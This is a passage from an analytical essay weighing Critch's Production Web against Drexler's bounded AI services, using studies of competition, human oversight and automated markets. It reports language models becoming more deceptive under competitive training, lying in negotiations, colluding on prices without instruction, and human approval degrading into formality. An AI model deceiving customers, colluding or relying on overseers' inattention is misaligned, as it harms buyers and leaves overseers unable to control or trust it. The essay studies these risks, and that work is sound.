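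They may also mean different costs. Christiano's saver is an owner who can put 95 per cent of her income into the most efficient firms available and spend the rest on people. Her *d* is about 0.04 even if a firm that kept its human managers would have a *d* of 0.5. Her strategy works only as long as the firms keep paying her, and in the Production Web they eventually stop.

### Whether uniform values are an advantage

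Critch thought A′ might get its advantage from being better at coordination, an idea he took from Wei Dai. Many industries have large economies of scale, but a company's coordination costs rise faster than its number of employees, which limits its size. Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that copies of one AGI could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than today's companies do. Aligning all the copies with the same person would be enough, even if they had no explicit utility functions.

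Christiano illustrated the general idea with research. If the people who produce research and the people who use it have different values, the producers may restrict access while they negotiate a price. Both groups could then fall behind a community that shares its research freely. Critch thought something like this was very likely. He expected the parts of each culture in charge of maximising production to cooperate so well with one another that they would overwhelm the cultures they came from.

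Christiano didn't see why the companies in the Production Web would cooperate, since they compete with one another for profit. If American and Chinese firms both make widgets, an American firm that gives its know-how to Chinese rivals will do worse than one that sells it, so competition will select against the generous firm. Similarly, a monopoly inside the web would charge other companies the most profitable price, even though they would all produce more if it charged only its costs. Critch answered that highly automated companies would negotiate faster and more inventively, so two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. That is plausible, but a firm that served human ends could negotiate in the same way.

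Dai's argument also gives more reason to think competition favours uniform values than to think it favours inhumane ones. A thousand copies of an AGI aligned with one kind person should coordinate as well as a thousand copies aligned with a ruthless one. Critch expects ruthlessness to win because he thinks power and production are simple to express, which would make them easier for different parties to bargain over than the things people care about. This may be true of separate firms, but copies with the same aims have much less to bargain over. If Dai is right, the likely result is one or a few enormous companies, which looks more like a unipolar future than like Critch's web. One critic of Dai expects differences in intelligence between AI systems to matter more than differences in coordination costs.

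Trust and loyalty may survive competition in some form if it rewards coordination. One commenter on the LessWrong post *When does competition lead to recognisable values* saw no reason to be confident that the resulting coalitions would include humans. The commenter noted that corporations also have reputations and make agreements, but "a world of corps only would be a dead one".

### What competing for an audience does to language models

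*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for customers, voters and readers changes what AI systems do. The study used two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different backgrounds, played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the pitches and chose one. In the other two tasks, the models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

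El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments. They then tested each trained model against its untrained version on new material and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content. The table shows their results for text feedback, where the harm measured is misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

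| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

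In their abstract, El and Zou describe Qwen's social media result as a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Both figures come from the same trained model, but their other headline pairs combine figures from different trained models. They pair a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 per cent. They also pair a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, which is Llama's, with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, which are Qwen's.

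Most kinds of harmful content became more common, but this was only loosely linked to winning. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better, and Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic facts such as age, education and income. Again the models became more popular, and misrepresentation and populism rose. On average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

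Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but does not show that false claims were the reason. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can use outside knowledge and punish a seller for inventing things.

The experiment doesn't measure *d* either. A firm that refused this kind of training would win only 42.5 per cent of contests against the trained Qwen on social media, but a firm could keep the training and refuse only the falsehoods. To measure the disadvantage of honesty, researchers could train another model on the same feedback, with a penalty for false claims, and see how much of the 7.5-point advantage it lost. El and Zou suggest something similar as future work.

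Bargaining experiments come closer to measuring that disadvantage. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language models and found that one extra lie per message, relative to the other side, went with a share of the deal 3.23 percentage points larger. A difference of one standard deviation in lying went with about 1.9 points, so an honest agent facing an opponent that lied that much more would lose nearly 4 per cent of its half of an evenly split deal. This loss is small, much closer to Christiano's estimate of *d* than to Critch's, though the finding is only a correlation. It also leaves out customers who refuse to deal with a liar again. Within these negotiations, agents with a better reputation than the other side tended to get a smaller share.

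Lying more doesn't always make a model more competitive. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against one another for work and usually deceived even when nobody had mentioned deception. One group won 80 per cent of multi-turn contests when deception wasn't mentioned, but lied more and won only 66 per cent when the instructions explicitly allowed it. By contrast, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models purely to get good deals for themselves made them deceptive, even though the training didn't reward deception and kept them close to their original behaviour. When two such models bargained with each other, their combined result was worse.

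Drexler had proposed a way to avoid manipulative advice. If an adviser's score is the probability that the client follows the advice multiplied by the value of the result, the adviser can raise its score by manipulating the client. Drexler would have developers optimise only the value of the result, assuming that the client follows the advice, so that making the client more likely to follow it doesn't raise the score. El and Zou's training instead rewards acceptance, regardless of whether the product suited the buyer.

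Drexler still warns, in section 25.7, that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages". AI will let people deceive others on a far larger scale in pursuit of profit and power, and he expects such deliberate uses to be the leading concern. He thinks effective countermeasures will probably also need AI that can influence large audiences. So oversight puts Drexler's safer adviser at a disadvantage too, because it may lose clients to one that flatters them.

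Buyers may increasingly be AI systems. El and Zou point out that sellers would then have reason to train their models to persuade buyers' models, and simulated customers would provide realistic practice. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a market for AI tools in which seller agents spontaneously tailor what they offer to the systems that choose among the tools, distorting the market.

### What bounded services change

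The models that El and Zou trained were quite similar to Drexler's services. Each produced one short message per task, and nobody gave it a goal that outlasted the message. The audience's choices still changed how the models wrote. Selection acts on firms and products from outside, so it doesn't require goals inside the AI. If a purchasing manager renews whichever shortlisting service saves her the most money, after a few years the surviving services will have the traits that go with low prices. One of those traits might be a tendency to overlook dangerous working conditions, even if no developer wanted that.

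Bounded services could lower *d* considerably. The manager can check a shortlist when it arrives instead of supervising an agent all day. A developer can test a fixed product once for all its customers, so the testing cost per customer falls as customers are added. Drexler argues that human oversight adds value to design work rather than impeding it, because finding out what people want is part of the job. If so, *d* may be zero or even negative, since firms that consult people make things that people prefer to buy. This argument is most convincing when the buyer can judge the product and bears its effects, and much less so when the harm falls on somebody else, such as a supplier's workers.

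The rules of a market also affect *d*. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a recurring finding that AI agents in marketplaces behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge, and proposes that marketplace operators penalise dishonest agents through their reputation. An effective penalty would lower *d* for honest agents, whether services or open-ended agents.

Dividing work into services can also raise *d*, because it creates more points at which somebody might ask for a human decision. One approval at the end of a quarter barely delays a firm's work. If the firm required approval between every pair of ten-second tasks, its services would spend most of their time waiting.

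Short contracts also speed up selection. A firm would find it expensive to replace an agent that had run its purchasing for ten years, but it can replace a negotiating service every week after comparing the prices it negotiates with those its rivals get. A bounded service has no reason to resist being replaced, which is one of the main attractions of Drexler's proposal. But when replacement is this easy, a service that gets slightly worse prices because it warns the manager about working conditions may not last beyond its first contract.

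## How people give up control of decisions

Competition can change who makes a firm's decisions as well as which services it keeps. Critch expects companies to hand more and more decisions to software because their rivals do. Drexler also expects them to hand over many decisions, but not the most important ones. Section 27 of his report is titled "Competitive pressures provide little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems", and in section 29 he calls the arguments to the contrary "surprisingly weak".

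### Why leaders might keep strategy for themselves

Drexler concedes that if AI systems make better decisions than people, taking speed and quality together, competition will drive people to let the systems decide. He expects this mostly with tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares at high frequency. A trading firm that waited for someone to approve each trade would lose money to firms that didn't.

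Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and what counts as a good result is often unclear. A five-year company plan can usually wait a week for the board, so quality matters more than speed. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades even though it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. People can deliberate slowly and still respond quickly if they decide on the response in advance.

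Drexler argues that a board worried about choosing worse than an AI system would can still make its own decisions, because a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. An advisory service could present four plans, with the costs, benefits and risks of each. It wouldn't need to combine these into one score, as long as it left out any plan that was worse than another in some respect and better in none. The board would choose a plan, and could change its mind the following year.

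A sudden shock might require a new strategy before the board had time to deliberate. Drexler thinks such shocks will be rare, particularly for leaders who have already had superintelligent advice. In an emergency, a leader could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". Leaders could also approve strategies that give AI systems more freedom in extraordinary circumstances.

Finally, he argues that handing higher-level decisions to an AI system brings leaders more risk and less benefit unless they are very confident that it will choose as they would. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forcibly removes them, perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them.

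That exception could be large. Suppose a board insists on approving every big contract, and its profits fall behind those of a rival whose software signs contracts by itself. The shareholders can replace the directors with people who ask for fewer approvals, even though the old directors wanted to keep their authority and the software did nothing to take it. Competition can select among leaders much as it selects among services, so a leader's wish to stay in charge offers little protection if the owners care only about returns.

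### Oversight from outside the loop

In section 24, Drexler explains how people could oversee automated AI research without slowing it down. He distinguishes participation, in which people act inside the research loop and may delay it, from guidance and monitoring, which happen outside it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by testing how well a new component works in an application. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the capabilities of finished components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous.

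He is right about routine delays, but monitoring is useful only if people sometimes intervene in time. If each round of research takes a month, a monitor who spends a day reading the results is hardly behind. If a round takes an hour, the loop will run another eight times during her working day. She can ask the laboratory to pause until she has finished, but that delays its work. Otherwise, she has to rely on being able to undo whatever happened while she was reading.

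### The board and its automated chief executive

In the discussion below his post, Critch described how a board could lose control. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive aligned with its board wouldn't just meet with the directors and explain where the company was heading. Critch replied that by then the directors would have told it to stop holding most such meetings.

In Critch's story, the chief executive meets the board regularly at first, and the directors' comments keep its decisions closer to what they want. The directors come to see these "alignment check-ins" as slow and bureaucratic, and worry that the company is becoming uncompetitive, so they tell the chief executive to act without checking in. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they answer with something like "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect".

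Other boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their chief executives manage to agree to slow down. The chief executive is following the directors' instructions, but it now makes many trade-offs that they would rather not have to make. Christiano thinks such a system is simply misaligned. Whether or not he is right, no step in the story requires an AI that seeks power. The chief executive may even have argued for keeping the meetings.

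One commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a system that skips a few may be only slightly misaligned. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the human effort needed to train the system, skipping it is much more serious. The amount of work also affects the competition between boards, because a rival gains little by dropping a quick, easy check.

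Drexler might reply that the board should keep choosing strategy and let the software handle the rest. Critch doesn't say which decisions the check-ins cover. If they cover only individual deals, a board that drops them could still decide which markets to enter. The story is a counterexample to section 27 only if the directors would also have noticed at the skipped check-ins that the company's direction was changing.

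If bounded services replaced the chief executive, somebody would have to renew the services' contracts, which would give the board a natural time to review their work. But the directors could make renewal automatic for the same reason they dropped the check-ins. Services therefore make it harder for a board to lose control through neglect, but the board could still give it up to save time.

### How small decisions settle large ones

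Drexler's division works best if strategic decisions are few, slow and separable from tactical ones. Suppose the company with the purchasing services makes bicycles. Its board decides once a year whether to keep selling repairable bicycles, with frames from a local workshop, or switch to cheaper ones from abroad. Between meetings, services set the prices, order the parts and recruit the staff.

Each week, the purchasing service finds a cheaper foreign supplier for 2 per cent of the workshop's remaining orders. After *n* weeks, the workshop has 0.98^*n* of its original orders. It needs at least half of them to survive, and it falls below half in week 35. Meanwhile, the pricing service lowers the price of the cheap bicycles to sell more of them. As mechanics leave, the recruitment service replaces them with warehouse staff because the warehouse is busier.

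By the annual meeting, the workshop has been out of business for about four months and many of the mechanics have gone. The advisory service can still offer excellent options, but making repairable bicycles would now require finding another workshop and training new people. The board will probably choose the cheap bicycles, and that may be sensible in its current position. However, no single order was large enough to deserve the board's attention.

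If the board met every six months, it would find in week 26 that the workshop still had 59 per cent of its orders, and could stop the decline. If the services became four times as fast and moved 2 per cent of the remaining orders four times a week, the workshop would fall below half of its orders in the ninth week, so even quarterly meetings would be too late. The directors have to meet more often as the services speed up to keep the same degree of control, but Critch expects them to meet less often as this happens.

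Guidance would work better than extra meetings here. The board could forbid the purchasing service from cutting the workshop's orders below 60 per cent of their original level. The company would lose some savings, but the directors wouldn't have to spend time on the matter later. They would, however, have to know in advance which of thousands of quantities to protect. Drexler suggests using his models of human approval to direct people's scarce attention. With these models, a monitoring service might warn the board in week 20 that the workshop was in trouble.

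Settling decisions in advance also has risks. In Critch's Flash War, leaders can take as long as they like to choose a strategy of automatic retaliation, and they keep full authority over it. But they don't decide whether a particular alarm is real, and everyone dies as a result of that decision.

### What doubling output did to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through a large increase in speed. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

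The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

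The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

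Human effort increased, which these shares don't show. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, and people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

This supports Critch's claim that review declines when production speeds up, even without any AI trying to escape it. It is weaker evidence for his explanation, because the pressure came from an internal target and the study doesn't show whether a rival forced the company to set it. The figures on review also describe a trend at one unusually enthusiastic company and don't isolate its cause. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews that point the same way, suggesting that growing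 numbers of pull requests lead teams to adopt AI for review.

Drexler could accept nearly all of this, because reviewing a single change to a program is tactical work and a human executive set the target. But how much of its code people should read is a strategic question for a software company, and the target didn't cover it. The company did make some deliberate choices, such as its decision late in the period to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The number it used to judge success measured the extra output but not who was checking it.

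Reduced review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. But a board under pressure has a good reason to continue if it sees no harm.

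### What people still decide

The best support for Drexler comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running software. A language model read each session and attributed every meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

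That is close to the division of labour in section 27, on a small scale. A plan for one coding session covers much less than a company's strategy, and the agent already made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions. The 70 per cent made by people also applies only to sessions in which a person took part. Anthropic left out the others, which it says are a substantial share of activity.

Surveys suggest that people keep some tasks for themselves for reasons unrelated to speed. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports a survey of 448 developers on how much autonomy they would accept from AI. They accepted less on tasks they identified with, and preferred to keep work that involved relationships or judging what people intended. Developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy, but years of software experience made no difference.

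*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy developers said they gave coding agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Even for planning, 13 per cent let the agent work independently, and even for testing, 12 per cent supervised it closely. If the least cautious developers also produce the most, competition gives employers a reason to hire more people like them.

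People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns, up from 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is roughly what Drexler calls monitoring.

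The interruptions are only partly reassuring. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among customers who build on its models, Anthropic found that humans were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when there are many steps, so people may be least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot.

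These findings also bear on Drexler's view that leaders will keep their authority as long as they lack confidence in AI. If an AI chief executive makes good decisions for two years, its board has more confidence in it and less reason to keep checking. This is dangerous if those decisions were routine and the next one is unusual.

Monitoring also requires products that let people intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found five that users could not easily steer until the agent had finished its task. Another six often ran in response to events, such as a new email, with nobody involved during the task. Twenty of the 30 had documented ways to pause or stop them.

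### Approval without attention

A person can keep the right to approve a decision and still have little control over it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. This also supports Drexler, since people seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. But most of the single actions are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want a different product, so the gap in attention could be smaller than the gap in rejections.

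Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, which became the default for most of its subscription plans in August 2026.

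Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its owner's policy allows. It recommends measuring how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they notice serious mistakes planted in harmless test proposals.

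Drexler describes an emergency procedure in which leaders choose quickly from a list of presumably excellent options. If it became routine, it would look much like giving up control. If 50 lists in a row have been excellent, a director has little reason to study the next one. Drexler's claim that leaders will keep their authority could then be true, but we would learn little from it about who is in control.

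Because human review is often poor, less is lost when an automated check replaces it. The automated check doesn't get tired, and could easily catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. But if it only compares each action with the user's request, it won't detect that the requests themselves are taking the company in a direction its directors would dislike. Every order in the bicycle company example would have passed such a check.

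### Oversight inside AI laboratories

Developers are now automating much of AI research, which provides a direct test of section 24. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. As of August 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. People are still providing guidance, as Drexler expected.

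Monitoring looks weaker because, as Bodkin and colleagues note, a person can approve work in this way without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who said "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models even to perceive the world. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen, and that these rates were far lower for automated accounts.

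People who stop reading code may also lose the ability to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learning a new programming library with AI became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors. A laboratory that relaxed its oversight to save time might therefore struggle to restore it later.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the laboratory would stop work on that piece and hold any release that depends on it until somebody can. The auditors would examine only a sample, so most research would continue without delay, much as Drexler wanted. But a laboratory that fails an audit would be delayed while a rival without audits could keep going.

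## How bounded systems cause harm by interacting

A board or an auditor examines one organisation's systems, but some outcomes depend on how several organisations' systems respond to one another. When none of those systems has an open-ended goal, such cases are a clean test of whether removing goal-directed agents removes the danger. There have been cases like this in bookselling and futures trading, and a more ambiguous one in petrol retailing.

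### A textbook for $23 million

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book by Peter Lawrence. Eisen reported in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the site offered 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. According to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), Eisen then checked every day and found that the sellers kept raising their prices.

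The two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software to set prices. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, profnath charged 99.83 per cent of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged 127 per cent of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact multiple for bordeebook, 1.270589. Both rules were sensible. Profnath could attract buyers by slightly undercutting its rival. A commenter on Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) thought that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, which would explain the markup.

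Call profnath's multiple *a* and bordeebook's *b*. In each round, profnath charges *a* times bordeebook's price, and bordeebook then charges *b* times the result. Therefore:

bordeebook's price after *n* rounds = starting price × (*ab*)^*n*

The price falls towards zero if *ab* is below 1, stays the same if *ab* is exactly 1, and grows without limit if *ab* is above 1. Here *ab* was about 1.268, so each round raised the price by nearly 27 per cent. Ten rounds multiply the price by 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. If bordeebook had started at $35.54, the same rules would have needed about 56 rounds to reach that peak, or eight weeks at one round a day.

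Neither seller could have found the problem by inspecting its own rule. If the other's price had stayed fixed, profnath's rule would have produced a small discount and bordeebook's an ordinary markup. To prevent runaway growth, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21 per cent, and it had no reason to do that unless it knew bordeebook's rule. The same can happen with more sellers. If they form a ring in which each sets its price as a multiple of the next seller's, prices keep rising whenever the product of all the multiples is greater than 1. For example, if four sellers each add 5 per cent and a fifth undercuts by 10 per cent, the product is about 1.09, so prices keep rising.

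Unlike Critch's control loop, which keeps a process on course, the booksellers' loop drove prices further and further from any sensible level. The outcome was agent-agnostic, since any two sellers using these multiples, even clerks with calculators, would have produced the same prices. But it wasn't robust, because one participant could end the spiral, which stopped when profnath noticed the price and cut it. It also did hardly any harm, because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

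### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this "Flash Crash" as an example of automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to step in. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

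They traced the crash to a trader who wanted to hedge a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and Mother Jones (2010) quote the findings on what followed:

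1. From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the program, high-frequency traders and others were selling together, and the futures fell by about 3 per cent. Some traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the share market.
3. High-frequency traders began to buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.
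4. By 2:45:27, the futures had fallen by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. One second later, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds.

The regulators warned that high trading volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales. When traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even though nobody new wants to keep them. The selling program responded to volume, so this resale could make it sell faster. Suppose that each contract it sells leads to *m* trades within the minute, counting its own sale, and that all other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute. Then:

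volume this minute = *B* + 0.09 × *m* × volume last minute

Volume grows without limit if 0.09 × *m* is above 1, which requires a little over 11 trades per contract. This is the same condition as the booksellers', with the program's 9 per cent and the other traders' *m* replacing the two multiples. The loop can also do damage below that threshold. With five trades per contract, volume settles at 1.8 times *B*, so the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would if volume were only *B*.

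The crash also shows how individually cautious systems can cause harm together. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog that quotes the findings, describes how traders' withdrawal can empty a market. One trader stopping hardly matters, but if many stop at once, sellers may find no offers left except the placeholder prices that market makers post to meet their obligations. A trading service that shuts itself down in strange conditions looks safe to its developer, but if every developer makes the same choice, buyers disappear when sellers most need them. A pause that applies to everyone avoids this because buyers and sellers return at the same time.

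Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts in the industry about the regulators' explanation. Hammond and colleagues cite later research that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. The selling program's exact share of the blame is therefore uncertain, but it seems clear that the fall depended on the way many traders' systems responded to one another.

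To choose the right bounds for a service, its owner has to know something about the systems it will meet. Drexler could fairly object that the selling program was badly specified, since its task ended after 75,000 contracts but had no price limit or minimum time. A price floor would have stopped it early, just as a ceiling would have stopped the booksellers. But the trader did limit sales to a share of trading volume, and that limit failed because other people's programs changed what volume indicated about the market.

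### Prices that stay too high

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2016 study that found repricing programs were common on Amazon, so many sellers there compete with one another's software. Economists worry less about rare extremes like million-dollar textbooks than about algorithmic collusion, in which independent pricing algorithms keep prices above the competitive level. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea emerged around 2015 and drew wide attention after Calvano and colleagues published experiments in 2020.

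Their programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. For a seller, the actions are prices, the reward is profit, and the situation can include what rivals charged last time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that such programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price when they meet repeatedly in a simulated market. They can do this without communicating or being told to cooperate.

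Economists usually explain lasting high prices by the threat of retaliation. Suppose *n* petrol stations charge the same high price and share a daily profit of *M* equally. A station that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of *M* today, but from tomorrow they match its price and nobody makes a profit. Let *δ* be the value that a station places on a dollar of tomorrow's profit compared with a dollar today. Undercutting is worth *M*, and keeping the price high is worth *M*/*n* divided by (1 − *δ*). The high price therefore lasts if:

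*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two stations need a *δ* of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. Software makes these thresholds easy to meet because it can change prices so often. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 0.9999 of a dollar today, which is in theory enough for thousands of stations. In practice, the more sellers there are, the harder it is for them to notice a price cut and respond together.

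Retaliation, unlike the booksellers' spiral, is a control loop in Critch's sense. If one station cuts its price, the others' response removes its reason for doing so, and prices can return to the higher level. The loop still depends on what the stations' owners want. A cooperative willing to sell petrol at cost could keep undercutting for years, as long as it had enough pumps for its customers.

Hammond and colleagues describe evidence from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9 per cent where they had competitors, and by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. The larger rise in two-station markets fits the theory that sellers cooperate more easily when there are fewer of them. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, a 28 per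 cent increase would add €1.40 to the cost of each 50-litre tank.

Even simple software can weaken competition. *Institutional AI* cites simulations from 2005 in which firms following simple adaptive rules cut their output almost to the level a monopolist would choose. Fish and colleagues found that language models, which are far more sophisticated, reached high prices without instructions to collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models and found that some kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers.

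### Whether a pricing system is a service or an agent

The booksellers' rules were plainly services, or something even simpler. Learning systems are harder to classify. A petrol station's pricing program has a narrow task, and each price it sets is a bounded result. It can't lobby the government or buy a competing station. But it may run for as long as the station is open, and if its training rewards total profit over many days, it fits the definition of a goal-directed agent, because it chooses prices over an open-ended period to bring about a state of the world. It still has very few possible actions.

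In section 14.8, Drexler lists money-maximisers among the adaptive, open-ended agents that people might build, which he says pose particularly difficult problems. The pricing program has the same objective as a money-maximiser, but its range of actions is too narrow to make Bostrom's convergent subgoals worth pursuing. Even if its objective were to maximise profit indefinitely, it could do nothing to keep itself running.

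The weight the program's objective gives to future profit matters more than whether the program is called a service or keeps learning. If the owner stopped it from learning after training, it would keep charging the high prices it had already learned. If she instead rewarded each price only for that day's profit, *δ* would be zero, and the threat of retaliation the next day would no longer keep the price up. But an owner who cares about annual profit has little reason to limit the objective this way, since her software would then start price wars.

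Removing the program's memory would not necessarily stop the stations from keeping prices high either. Drexler expects developers to use fixed services that keep no memory between problems and so make "history-blind" decisions. But the station can store its rivals' prices in an ordinary file and give the file to a fresh service every morning. The service could follow the rule "charge the high price unless a rival undercut us yesterday, and otherwise match the rival". Applying this rule takes a fraction of a second and involves no plan for the future, but if both stations follow it, neither gains much by cutting its price. The long-term pattern then comes from the rule and the file, so no running system needs a long-term goal.

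### Experiments with markets of AI agents

Customers may soon use AI systems to shop as often as sellers use them to set prices. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study this. Each customer has a language model as an assistant, and each business has one as its agent. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches for restaurants, questions their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. If the order meets every requirement, the customer gains twice the average price of the food, minus what she paid. Otherwise, she loses what she paid.

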